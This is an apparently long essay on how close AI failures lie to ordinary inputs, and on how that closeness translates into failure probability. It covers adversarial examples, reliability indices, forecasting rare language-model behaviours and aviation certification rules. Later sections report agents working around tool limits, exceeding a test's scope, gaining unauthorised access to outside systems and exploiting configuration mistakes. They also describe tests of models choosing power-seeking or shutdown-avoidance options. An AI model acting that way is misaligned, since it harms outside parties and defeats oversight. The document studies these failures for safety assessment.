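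A regulator could also ask for a weaker guarantee that covers every input, for example by requiring a margin only when the software is confident. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) describes how to look for the lowest level of confidence above which no permitted change alters the answer. The software could then switch from 30 to 80 partway along the vandal's row, as long as its confidence was low on both sides of the switch.

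The software could also be allowed to decline to answer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* adds an output for this, used for inputs near a boundary, and requires only that inputs within the margin of each other never get different ordinary answers. The software could read photographs 1 to 6 as 30, decline to read photograph 7, and read photographs 8 to 12 as 80. Photographs 6 and 8 are about 0.18 apart, so this satisfies the requirement at a margin of 0.1. But the car still needs a speed when the software declines to answer, and the regulator would have to check that this speed is safe.

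## How rare failures can lie close to most inputs

System B fails only once in a billion uses, yet nearly every ordinary photograph is within 3 per cent of one that it would misread. In the simplest mathematical model of a photograph, every system with that failure rate has failures that close to almost every input, however it was built. Real photographs don't fit the model exactly, so the result may not hold for them.

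### One failure in a billion

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a brightness value for red, green and blue. Suppose that these numbers vary independently from picture to picture, each following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. For each number, the squared difference between a picture and the average picture is σ² on average, so the straight-line distance between the two pictures is typically √150,528 × σ, or about 388σ.

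Now suppose the software takes a weighted sum of the brightness values and fails whenever the total is too high. Its failure region is then everything beyond a flat boundary. Whether a picture causes a failure depends only on its position along the direction perpendicular to that boundary, and this position also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. A normal variable is more than 6.0 standard deviations above its average one time in a billion, so if the software fails once in a billion uses, the boundary is 6.0σ from the average picture.

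Half of all pictures are on the same side of the average as the boundary, which puts them within 6.0σ of a failure, and 99.9 per cent of pictures are within 9.1σ. These distances are 1.5 and 2.3 per cent of the 388σ between a typical picture and the average one. Only about one picture in 100 million has no failure within 3 per cent of that distance.

For any failure probability p, write Φ(x) for the chance that a normal variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. Since Φ(−6.0) is about 10⁻⁹, Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁹) is about −6.0. For a flat boundary:

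distance within which half of all inputs have a failure = −σΦ⁻¹(p)

The number of pixels doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects how far apart ordinary pictures are. If an input were a single number, it would typically be about σ from the average, and a failure at 6.0σ would be well outside the normal range. With 150,528 numbers, ordinary pictures are 388σ from the average, so 6.0σ is tiny by comparison.

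Suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the software gives every value a weight of the same size, some positive and some negative. Moving a picture 6.0σ towards the boundary then means raising or lowering each value by about 0.004. This change is too small to see, since it is one step on the 256-level scale computers normally use for brightness.

Random noise of the same size is almost harmless. If each value moves up or down by 0.004 at random, about half the moves push the picture away from the boundary, and they nearly cancel out the rest. The picture typically gets only about 0.015σ closer to the boundary, which is 1/388 of the distance it covers when every value moves in the direction that brings it closer. System B can therefore tolerate dirt and camera noise despite being so close to failure, but an adversary can choose the direction of every change.

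Reducing the failure rate hardly helps, as the table shows for pictures of this size.

| Failure probability | Half of inputs have a failure within | 99.9 per cent have one within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ (0.6%) | 5.4σ (1.4%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7σ (1.0%) | 6.8σ (1.8%) |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0σ (1.5%) | 9.1σ (2.3%) |
| 1 in 10³³ | 12.0σ (3.1%) | 15.1σ (3.9%) |

Doubling the distance from 6.0σ to 12.0σ requires lowering the failure probability to about 10⁻³³. If eight billion people had each used such a system once a second since the Big Bang, the chance that it had ever failed would be less than one in 100,000.

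### Why rearranging the failures doesn't help

Perhaps engineers could keep the same failure rate but move the failures further from ordinary inputs. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality rules this out for normally distributed inputs. The oldest result of this kind is about fences: of all fields with a given area, a round one needs the least fence. A field of any other shape has a longer edge, so more of the surrounding land is close to it. For normally distributed inputs, the region with the least probability close to it is one with a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues give the theorem in a form that covers any failure region with probability p:

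share of inputs within distance t of a failure ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t ÷ σ)

With p = 10⁻⁹ and t = 6.0σ, the right-hand side is Φ(0), or one half. With t = 9.1σ, it is Φ(3.1), or 99.9 per cent. The distances in the table are therefore the largest possible, and any other arrangement of equally rare failures would put at least as many inputs within those distances of a failure.

For example, suppose the failures are split between two flat boundaries on opposite sides of the average picture. Each region needs only half the probability, so each boundary can be slightly further out, at 6.1σ. But a picture's distance to failure is now its distance to whichever boundary is closer, so half of all pictures are within 5.4σ of a failure instead of 6.0σ.

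Or suppose the software fails only on the one in a billion pictures that differ most from the average. Because each picture contains so many independent numbers, its distance from the average hardly varies. Nearly all pictures are between 386σ and 390σ away, and the most extreme billionth begins at about 392σ. Half of all pictures are therefore within about 4.2σ of a failure.

System A can't exist in this model. Because its failure probability is 1 in 10,000, at least half of its inputs would have a failure within 1 per cent, but almost none of System A's ordinary inputs have one within 3 per cent. Engineers would have to reduce the failure probability to about 10⁻³¹ to give even half of the inputs a 3 per cent margin.

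### From distance to probability in structural engineering

Structural engineers use the same relation in reverse, to calculate the probability of failure from the distance to failure. According to *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023), they commonly think of a structure's reliability as its "proximity to failure".

Suppose that beams of a certain type can carry 100 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and that the heaviest load in a year is 60 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Both follow normal distributions, and a beam fails if the load exceeds its strength. A beam of average strength fails only if the load is 5 standard deviations above average. But a beam also fails if its strength is 2.4 standard deviations below average and the load is 3.2 above, because both are then 85.6 kilonewtons.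 This combination is √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4.0 standard deviations from the average strength and load in a straight line, and no other failing combination is closer.

This shortest distance is the Hasofer-Lind reliability index, named after Michael Hasofer and Niels Lind, who proposed it in 1974. Engineers write it as β. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) publishes a model code for such calculations, and JCSS's *Reliability Analysis Principles* converts the index into a probability:

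failure probability ≈ Φ(−β)

Rearranging the earlier formula gives the beam a failure probability of Φ(−4.0), or about 3 in 100,000 a year. Engineers also set targets for the index. JCSS's *Target Reliability* suggests a minimum of 4.2 for the most common design situation, or about one failure in 100,000 a year.

The conversion is possible because the index already accounts for probability. Like Buijsman's distance for loan applications, it measures each quantity relative to how much that quantity usually varies. Pixel distance makes no such adjustment. This causes no problem in the model of a photograph only because the model assumes that every brightness value varies by the same amount.

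The conversion also assumes that the boundary is flat, or nearly so. In an example from *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), an index of 2.74 gave a failure probability of 0.307 per cent, close to the 0.287 per cent from a simulation with ten million random trials. For other boundaries, the formula can be badly wrong. The software that fails only on the most extreme pictures has its nearest failure 392 standard deviations from the average picture. The formula converts this to a probability of practically zero, although the software fails once in a billion uses. The formula can also overestimate the probability. If the only failures were in a tiny pocket 2 standard deviations from the average, it would give 2.3 per cent, however rarely an input landed in the pocket. JCSS therefore recommends simulation as a check, particularly where the boundary may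 have more than one nearest point.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Early evidence that trained networks behave like this came from an artificial task. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (a later version of *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify points by which of two spheres they were on. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and each point was a list of 500 numbers. The task has a perfect solution, because a point's distance from the centre determines which sphere it is on.

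The researchers trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched the surface of the inner sphere for errors, starting from random points, and found some at an average distance of 0.18 from those points. Among 10,000 random points on the same sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart, so a typical point was far closer to an error than to other typical points. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

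Gilmer and colleagues also proved a version of the inequality for spheres. If a network misclassifies a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error can't be much more than −Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √n, where n is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of one in ten million, this limit is about 0.23. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the maximum.

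One of the three designs was simple enough to show how errors can be so rare and so close. The researchers could reduce everything the network had learned to 500 numbers, and the network would make no errors if each number was between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the numbers were outside that range. Yet the network's estimated error rate was far below one in a billion, because it added up 500 terms and the mistakes in those terms nearly always cancelled out. The mistakes added up only at points with an unusual combination of coordinates.

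When the same network was trained on 50 million points, all 500 numbers were in the right range and it made no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to systems that sometimes fail. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another reliable way to separate the spheres, which is to count how many known points are within a set distance of a new one. A point on the inner sphere has a great many of these neighbours and a point on the outer sphere has almost none, so moving a point slightly doesn't change the answer.

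### Noisy copies of a photograph

Real photographs don't lie on spheres, but the inequality also applies to copies of a photograph with normally distributed noise added. Ford and colleagues used this to test whether failures near ordinary photographs need any special explanation. Suppose a network with a flat boundary misclassifies 1 per cent of the noisy copies of a small colour picture made up of 3,072 numbers, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical noisy copy is a straight-line distance of 5.54 from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away.

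The boundaries of real networks aren't flat, so the researchers measured several networks trained on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each photograph, they found the amount of noise that made a network wrong 1 per cent of the time, then searched for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. In one example, a network mistook 0.1 per cent of noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.25, and the search found one at 0.19, whereas a typical noisy copy was about 31 from the original. When the researchers looked for any wrong answer, rather than only a poodle, they found one at 0.024.

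Ford and colleagues conclude that we should expect networks that make errors in noise to have nearby failures. But the inequality covers only noisy copies of a photograph, so its failure probability is the rate of failure in the noise the researchers chose, not in actual use. A car's camera, for example, mostly receives photographs with far less noise.

The experiments also included an adversarially trained network that had some of System A's strengths and weaknesses. Adversarial training moved errors further from ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and helped the network cope with noise. In the thickest simulated fog, however, it classified only 44 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the ordinary network. A developer who measured only the distance to failure would have counted adversarial training as an improvement.

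### When a System A is possible

In the model of a photograph, pictures vary equally in every direction, but real pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated the effect with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They drew a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, with 1 per cent of the digits beyond it. If a system failed on exactly those digits, the average distance from a digit to the nearest failure would be 6.59. They drew a second boundary across a direction in which the digits hardly vary, with 0.01 per cent of the digits beyond it. The average distance to that boundary was 0.084, so failures beyond the second boundary would be 100 times rarer than those beyond the first but almost 80 times closer.

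Because the boundary at 6.59 exists, nobody can prove that every system with a 1 per cent error rate on MNIST has errors closer than that on average. The real networks tested did have closer errors. An ordinary network that was wrong on 0.7 per cent of digits had an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3. A network that another team had trained adversarially was wrong twice as often, but its average distance was 5.0. Gilmer and colleagues caution that the true distance was probably somewhat smaller, since a search can miss the nearest error.

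The extra distance didn't help that team's network cope with noise. Ford and colleagues found that when random specks covered part of the image, the network classified only 27.5 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 81.4 per cent for an ordinary network. They treat MNIST as a special case because a network can learn to turn every pixel fully black or fully white, which removes small changes but not specks.

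Photographs may also form separate groups, which makes System A possible. Suppose 9,999 photographs in 10,000 show ordinary signs and the other shows one half buried in snow. Each kind follows a normal distribution around its own average, with the two averages 50σ apart. The software reads every ordinary photograph correctly up to a flat boundary halfway between the averages, and misreads everything beyond it. Its failure probability is 1 in 10,000, the same as System A's. But half of the ordinary photographs are at least 25σ from a failure, and 99.9 per cent are at least 21.9σ away, or 5.6 per cent of the typical 388σ.

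The inequality still holds for the ordinary photographs on their own. They are this far from a failure because they almost never cause one, and nearly all of the software's failures come from the snowy group. If one ordinary photograph in 10,000 caused a failure, then by the inequality half of the ordinary photographs would again be within 3.7σ of a failure. To tell how close failures are to ordinary use, we therefore need to know which photographs cause them, as well as the average failure rate and the spread of the photographs.

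Researchers disagree about how well the impossibility results describe natural pictures. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, argue that such results can be too general to apply, since people recognise things in pictures quite robustly. They prove that the existence of a robust classifier depends on whether the data are concentrated in small parts of the input space. Natural photographs plausibly are concentrated in this way, because almost every random list of brightness values looks like static. But developers may fail to train a robust classifier even when one exists, as happened with the spheres.

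### Simple questions that the best models get wrong

These experiments used image classifiers that are now old. The evidence about closeness is less direct for today's large language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions, which differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. Each model attempted every question six times.

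The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers used the results to estimate that these models would answer all four versions in a family correctly, four times each, an average of 85.8 per cent of the time.

Some of this drop occurs because small chances of error add up over repeated tries. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. If its chances of success on the four versions were independent, it would get all four right about 91.5 per cent of the time. If all sixteen tries were independent, it would get them all right only 70 per cent of the time. It actually got all sixteen right 92.4 per cent of the time, so asking the same question again made little difference. Astra mostly got particular questions wrong every time, as a system with a fixed failure region would. Other models were less consistent.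 On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

The results for related versions are more relevant to closeness, because a small edit was often enough to turn a question that a model reliably answered into one that it got wrong. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a family of four versions, it usually failed on only one version and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. This was true of 61 to 85 per cent of such families, depending on the model. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed tries.

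But the way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions makes failures look more common, and probably closer, than they are in ordinary use. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and a new version only if at least one of seven models did. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection didn't target those models directly, but newer models may share weaknesses with older ones. The error rates of 2 to 4 per cent therefore don't measure the probability of failure in any deployment. To find out whether a language model resembles System B, researchers would have to take a random sample of the questions people ask it and count how many have a slightly different version that it gets wrong.

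## How the choice of inputs turns closeness into probability

A failure that lies close to almost every input may happen every day or never, depending on what selects the inputs. Suppose each input starts as an ordinary photograph that the software reads correctly, and something then alters it by up to 3 per cent. Then:

failure probability = share of ordinary photographs with a failure within 3 per cent × chance that the alteration to such a photograph produces a failure

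The first number measures closeness. For System B it is nearly 1, so the failure probability is roughly the second number, which depends on where the alterations come from. The second number is about one in a billion if they come from dirt and camera noise, and close to 1 if they come from someone who knows exactly which alteration to make. It is somewhere in between if they come from changed conditions or from AI agents that keep trying things until a task is done.

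### Ordinary use

In ordinary use, nobody chooses inputs with the system's failures in mind, so a close failure can stay unlikely for a very long time. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A 5,000-year fault can still be triggered by an input one keystroke away from what people type every day, if hardly anyone presses that key.

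Developers who look for the failures closest to ordinary photographs may therefore spend their time on ones that no user will encounter. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* proposes looking instead for close failures that are relatively likely to occur in use. Zhao compares the two purposes of testing to a driving lesson and a driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres because that is where the learner makes mistakes, but the number of mistakes in those lessons is a poor estimate of how often the learner will go wrong on the way to work.

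Language models add a complication because people can word the same request in many ways. Zhao measures a model's reliability on a single request as the chance that it answers acceptably, given how often its users choose each wording and format. He cites a study in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. As he points out, this difference doesn't show how often the bad formats cause failures in practice, because that depends on how often users encounter them.

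Suppose an app answers questions about medicines, and its model gives a wrong answer whenever a blank line comes before the question. If users leave a blank line before one question in 10,000, the app fails once in 10,000 uses. If the next update to the app inserts a blank line before every question, it fails every time. The model is the same in both cases, and adding a blank line was always enough to make it fail.

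### When conditions change

The cell model of Zhao and colleagues, which divides the possible inputs into small cells, makes it possible to calculate the effect of a change in conditions. If a cell's local failure rate is how often the software is wrong on inputs drawn at random from that cell, then:

failure probability = the sum, over all cells, of (share of use × local failure rate)

Each cell has to be small enough that the same answer is right for every input in it. Otherwise, there would be no single right answer to check the software against. Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that, in standard image collections, pictures with different right answers are well separated. The half-painted 30 sign is an exception. If a cell contains pictures with different right answers, the researchers cautiously count every input in it as a failure.

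Suppose all the inputs to a car's sign reader fall into three cells. The table shows what happens if the car moves from Spain to Norway and snow-covered signs rise from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent of inputs in use.

| Cell | Local failure rate | Share of use in Spain | Failures per million uses in Spain | Share of use in Norway | Failures per million uses in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signs | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.9 |
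| Wet or worn signs | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0999 | 1.0 | 0.099 | 1.0 |
| Snow-covered signs | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10.0 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 1 | 11.9 | 1 | about 1,002 |

In Spain, the failure probability is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and snow-covered signs cause 84 per cent of the failures although they account for only one in 10,000 uses. In Norway, the failure probability is about 1.0 × 10⁻³, 84 times as high, although no photograph is closer to a failure than it was in Spain.

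An unweighted average of the three local rates would give a failure probability of 3.3 per cent, far too high for either country. Zhao and colleagues found that weighting by use lowered the estimate for a classifier of handwritten digits from 10.7 per cent, the unweighted average over the cells they tested, to 3.7 per cent. In an artificial example where the software's weak spot was in a heavily used area, weighting raised the estimate from 0.30 to 0.49 per cent.

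The main practical difficulty is the number of cells. The artificial example needed 62,500 cells even though each input had only two numbers, and the total grows exponentially as inputs get longer. For images, Zhao and colleagues tested only the most heavily used cells. They suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99 per cent of use, then assuming that the software fails in the remaining cells either always or at an average rate.

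The choice between these assumptions matters a great deal for a system like System A, whose failures are all in rarely used cells. Suppose an assessor in Spain skips the snow-covered signs. If she assumes the software always misreads them, she gets 102 failures per million uses, almost nine times the true figure. If she assumes it reads them as well as the other signs, she gets 1.9, about a sixth of the true figure.

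She would do better to test the snow-covered signs separately. A random sample of use in Spain would need ten million photographs to include about 1,000 of them. If she collects 1,000 directly and the software misreads 100, she can multiply the 10 per cent failure rate by the 0.0001 share of use to estimate how often these failures occur in Spain. An assessor can therefore estimate reliability from tests that concentrate on likely failures, as long as she corrects for how often each kind of input occurs.

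System B is different because its failures are spread thinly over almost every cell. The cell model assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, which gives every cell a tiny local failure rate. More snow would therefore hardly affect System B. It would be in danger if something changed within the cells, such as a new lens that left the same faint mark on every photograph. In the simple model with normally distributed pictures and a flat boundary, suppose that the mark moves every picture a distance t towards the boundary. Then:

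new failure probability = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old failure probability) + t ÷ σ)

A t of 1σ is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the typical distance between a picture and the average one, and it raises the failure probability from one in a billion to about one in 3.5 million. A t of 3σ raises it to about one in 740. Most marks would do almost no harm, for the same reason that random noise doesn't. Few changes in conditions affect System B, but one that does could make its failures a million times more common.

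### Cells for language models

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the cell model and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They argue that knowing what proportion of nearby inputs fail is more useful than knowing whether any do, because every practical application tolerates some risk. That is a good reason to prefer the proportion for ordinary use, but it assumes that nobody is choosing which of the nearby inputs the system receives.

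For language models, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) replaces cells with kinds of task, such as coding, and divides these further, for instance by programming language. Test results for one programming language then also inform the estimate for another. Zhao reports that in the paper's evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. It would fail about 13 per cent of the time if nine in ten questions came from the easier set, and about 41 per cent of the time if nine in ten came from the harder one.

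The shares of use are also uncertain, particularly for rare inputs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of language models working together, uses a method that in effect adds a few imaginary uses to the record and lets them fall in any cell. Suppose a record of 1,000 photographs contains no snow-covered signs, and the assessor adds two imaginary uses. The share of snow-covered signs could then be anything from zero to 2 in 1,002. In the three-cell example, the estimated failure probability would range from about 2 to 200 per million uses, a hundredfold uncertainty that would remain even if the assessor knew the local failure rates exactly.

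### An adversary

In the model with normally distributed pictures, suppose that an adversary can move any picture by up to 7σ in a direction of her choice, which is 1.8 per cent of the typical distance between a picture and the average one. At least Φ(−6.0 + 7), or 84 per cent, of pictures then have one of System B's failures within her reach. She can therefore make System B fail on most pictures, although it fails only once in a billion times in ordinary use.

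She still has to find it, and random alterations are as harmless as camera noise, so guessing is practically hopeless. She needs information about the software, which she might get by studying a copy of it or by watching how its answers change. Keeping the software secret and limiting how often a user can retry make success less likely, although they don't move any failure further away.

The overall failure probability also depends on how many photographs adversaries alter. If they alter one in a million and succeed with 84 per cent of those, System B's failure probability rises to about 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, 840 times its usual level but still far below System A's. System B becomes more likely to fail than System A only if adversaries alter more than about one photograph in 8,400. This assumes that the alterations do not affect System A, which is almost always true of changes below 3 per cent. An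 adversary who can pile snow onto road signs would find System A easier to attack.

An assessor can't get the share of altered photographs from past records, as she can with snow-covered signs, because adversaries respond to what they learn and what they stand to gain. Zhao therefore says that reliability estimates cannot replace a separate security argument. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add that such an argument normally starts with an explicit account of the threat.

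### How remote is an attack?

Vandenburgh argues that people can gain knowledge from software even if an adversary could trick it. Human judgement can be tricked too. A zoo could paint a mule to look like a zebra and fool its visitors, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras, because worlds with painted mules are remote. Such tricks undermine knowledge only where they are common, as in an example by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver looks at a real barn in an area where most of the other "barns" are papier-mâché fronts. He doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at one of the fronts.

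In Vandenburgh's view, worlds with attackers are remote from a system unless it is used somewhere attacks are likely enough. He makes a similar point about changed conditions. If software mistakes SARS for Covid, a correct diagnosis of Covid is safe in a hospital that rarely sees SARS, but unsafe in one that sees it often. He suggests the close worlds may be those with a probability above some threshold. If the threshold were 1 per cent, SARS would be a remote possibility when one in 5,000 patients diagnosed with Covid actually had SARS, and a close one when one in 20 did.

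A threshold of this kind makes closeness depend on probability and removes one of the main attractions of the safety condition. With a threshold of 1 per cent, Suzy could know from the odds alone that her lottery ticket had lost. System B's misreadings would also count as remote in ordinary use, however small the change that produced them.

Vandenburgh's view of attackers works well for a hospital that controls its own X-ray machine because, as he says, the hospital can keep attackers away from the images instead of making the software resist them. An open public service can't do this so easily. Vandenburgh accepts in a footnote that software may have to withstand attacks in settings such as social media, where inputs are hard to secure and some users have good reasons to deceive it.

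That concession covers a lot of today's AI, since anyone can send a question or a picture to a public chatbot. Strangers can also try repeatedly and tell others what worked. The number of attacks on a public service probably depends on how easy it is to attack, whereas the number of barn fronts in Goldman's example doesn't depend on how easily the driver is fooled. If failures are close to ordinary inputs, attacks may take little effort, and easy attacks attract more people, so closeness can make failures more probable.

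The threshold also gives different results for users and operators. Suppose adversaries alter one photograph in a million. For a driver, an attack on the next photograph is remote, so she can know what the sign says. But if the service handles a million photographs a day, at least one attack a week is almost certain, and the operator can't treat that as remote.

If closeness instead depends on how little would have to change, as Pritchard thinks, an attack on an open service can be close even if it is improbable. Only one of the service's millions of users would have to decide differently. To attack the hospital, someone would also have to get past its locks and passwords. Restricting access helps by both measures. The two can give different results for an open service that nobody has attacked yet. The absence of past attacks is weak evidence in that case, because a successful method may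 appear at any time after launch.

### Forecasting rare failures

Someone who learns nothing from earlier attempts can still succeed by making enough of them. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request many times and then answer it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a small test could predict such failures in much heavier use.

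They call the chance that a particular request produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. In a small test, even the highest of these probabilities may be too low for the behaviour to appear. But with more requests, the highest value tends to rise. Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. The method assumes that:

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

Jones and colleagues fit the constants C and k to the ten highest values in the test. For example, suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves from 8 to 4, so the method predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. One request in 10,000 would have a probability of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 at least 10⁻¹. A developer who tested 1,000 requests would probably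 see no failures, but could expect 100,000 similar requests to include one that produces a failure about one time in ten.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four models, all versions of Claude from 2024, were to produce a specific harmful statement in response. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest probability of that statement among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method based on a bell curve. Underestimates, the more dangerous error, occurred 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

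The researchers also predicted the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 requests. This chance was sometimes high even though no single request was likely to produce one.

In another experiment, which involved no attempt at misuse, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions of the kind a developer might write, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being switched off or move its own data elsewhere. On average, the predicted highest probability of choosing the bad option was off by 0.05, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad option the more likely choice.

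These results come from older models and artificial questions, and a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does in a real task. The largest predictions covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, but a popular service may receive a million times as many as the test in a day. More fundamentally, the test requests and the later ones came from the same source, so the method predicts what happens with more of the same use. Jones and colleagues did not study changed conditions or adversaries who adapt.

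The method also requires failures that occur partly by chance. If a sign reader always gives the same output for the same photograph, every photograph it reads correctly has an elicitation probability of zero. A test of System B would then probably produce only zeros, with no trend to extend.

Jones and colleagues compare their approach with deliberately searching for inputs that cause a failure. A search can find failures that are too rare ever to come up in use, as System B's would be if nobody attacked it. It can also miss failures that do come up, if it covers the wrong kind of change. Someone who searched for System A's failures by making small changes to ordinary photographs would miss the ones involving snow.

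### Agents that search

An AI agent partly chooses the situations it encounters, so it can reach unlikely failures without intending harm, simply by continuing until it finishes its task.

Suppose an agent could try 1,000 different options. Ten would complete the task, and one of those ten is the only option that breaks a rule. A single random attempt breaks the rule one time in 1,000. But if the agent tries options at random until one works, it breaks the rule one time in ten. If someone then blocks the nine permitted solutions, it breaks the rule every time. An agent trained to respect the rule would break it less often, but the training has to keep working each time another permitted attempt fails.

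An agent could reach System B's failures in a similar way. It might submit photographs of damaged cars to an insurer's software and, after each rejection, change the crop or brightness and try again. Random changes would almost never trigger a failure as specific as System B's. But if the software returned a score with each rejection, the agent could keep the changes that raised the score and gradually approach a false approval, much as an adversary would.

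Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases in which Claude worked around obstacles, for example by using link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. The company calls the real-world impact minimal. The cases fit the idea that search leads agents to failures, but they don't show that random use would have missed these failures. Showing that would require comparing how often the same failures occur with and without the search.

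Counts from other incidents give a rough idea of how much the task matters. The UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

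Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million records of activity by the company's models, most of them unrelated to hacking exercises. The search found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 120 million records, and no others of similar severity. Anthropic had found three of the four in an earlier search of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, or about one in 47,000.

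The three rates differ enormously, but search is not the only possible reason, because the tests also used different models and set-ups. In the four cases, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The 481 million records also include many tasks that gave the model no opportunity to reach an outside system.

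Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives more direct evidence that agents find unintended openings. It reports that models took advantage of various configuration mistakes in the company's closed test environments, though none of this compromised an outside system.

Anthropic considers the behaviour in the four cases unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. On this view, the failures come from a cell with a high local failure rate but a very small share of use. That share would grow if more customers used agents to test the security of their own networks. However, the safeguards on released models, which were off in these tests, should lower the local rate.

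## What certification rules ask for

Regulators have limited the risk of rare disasters for decades, and their rules draw on both probability and closeness. The rule for airliners is the clearest example. It sets a very low limit on the probability of a catastrophe and also bans some designs that meet that limit.

### One in a billion, and never from a single fault

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. The current form of its rule 25.1309, set out in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect in September 2024. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the rule, such a failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. The European rule has the same two requirements.

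"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour and allows less severe failures to be more common.

| Severity | Possible effects | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
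| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted systems to cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total, which is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

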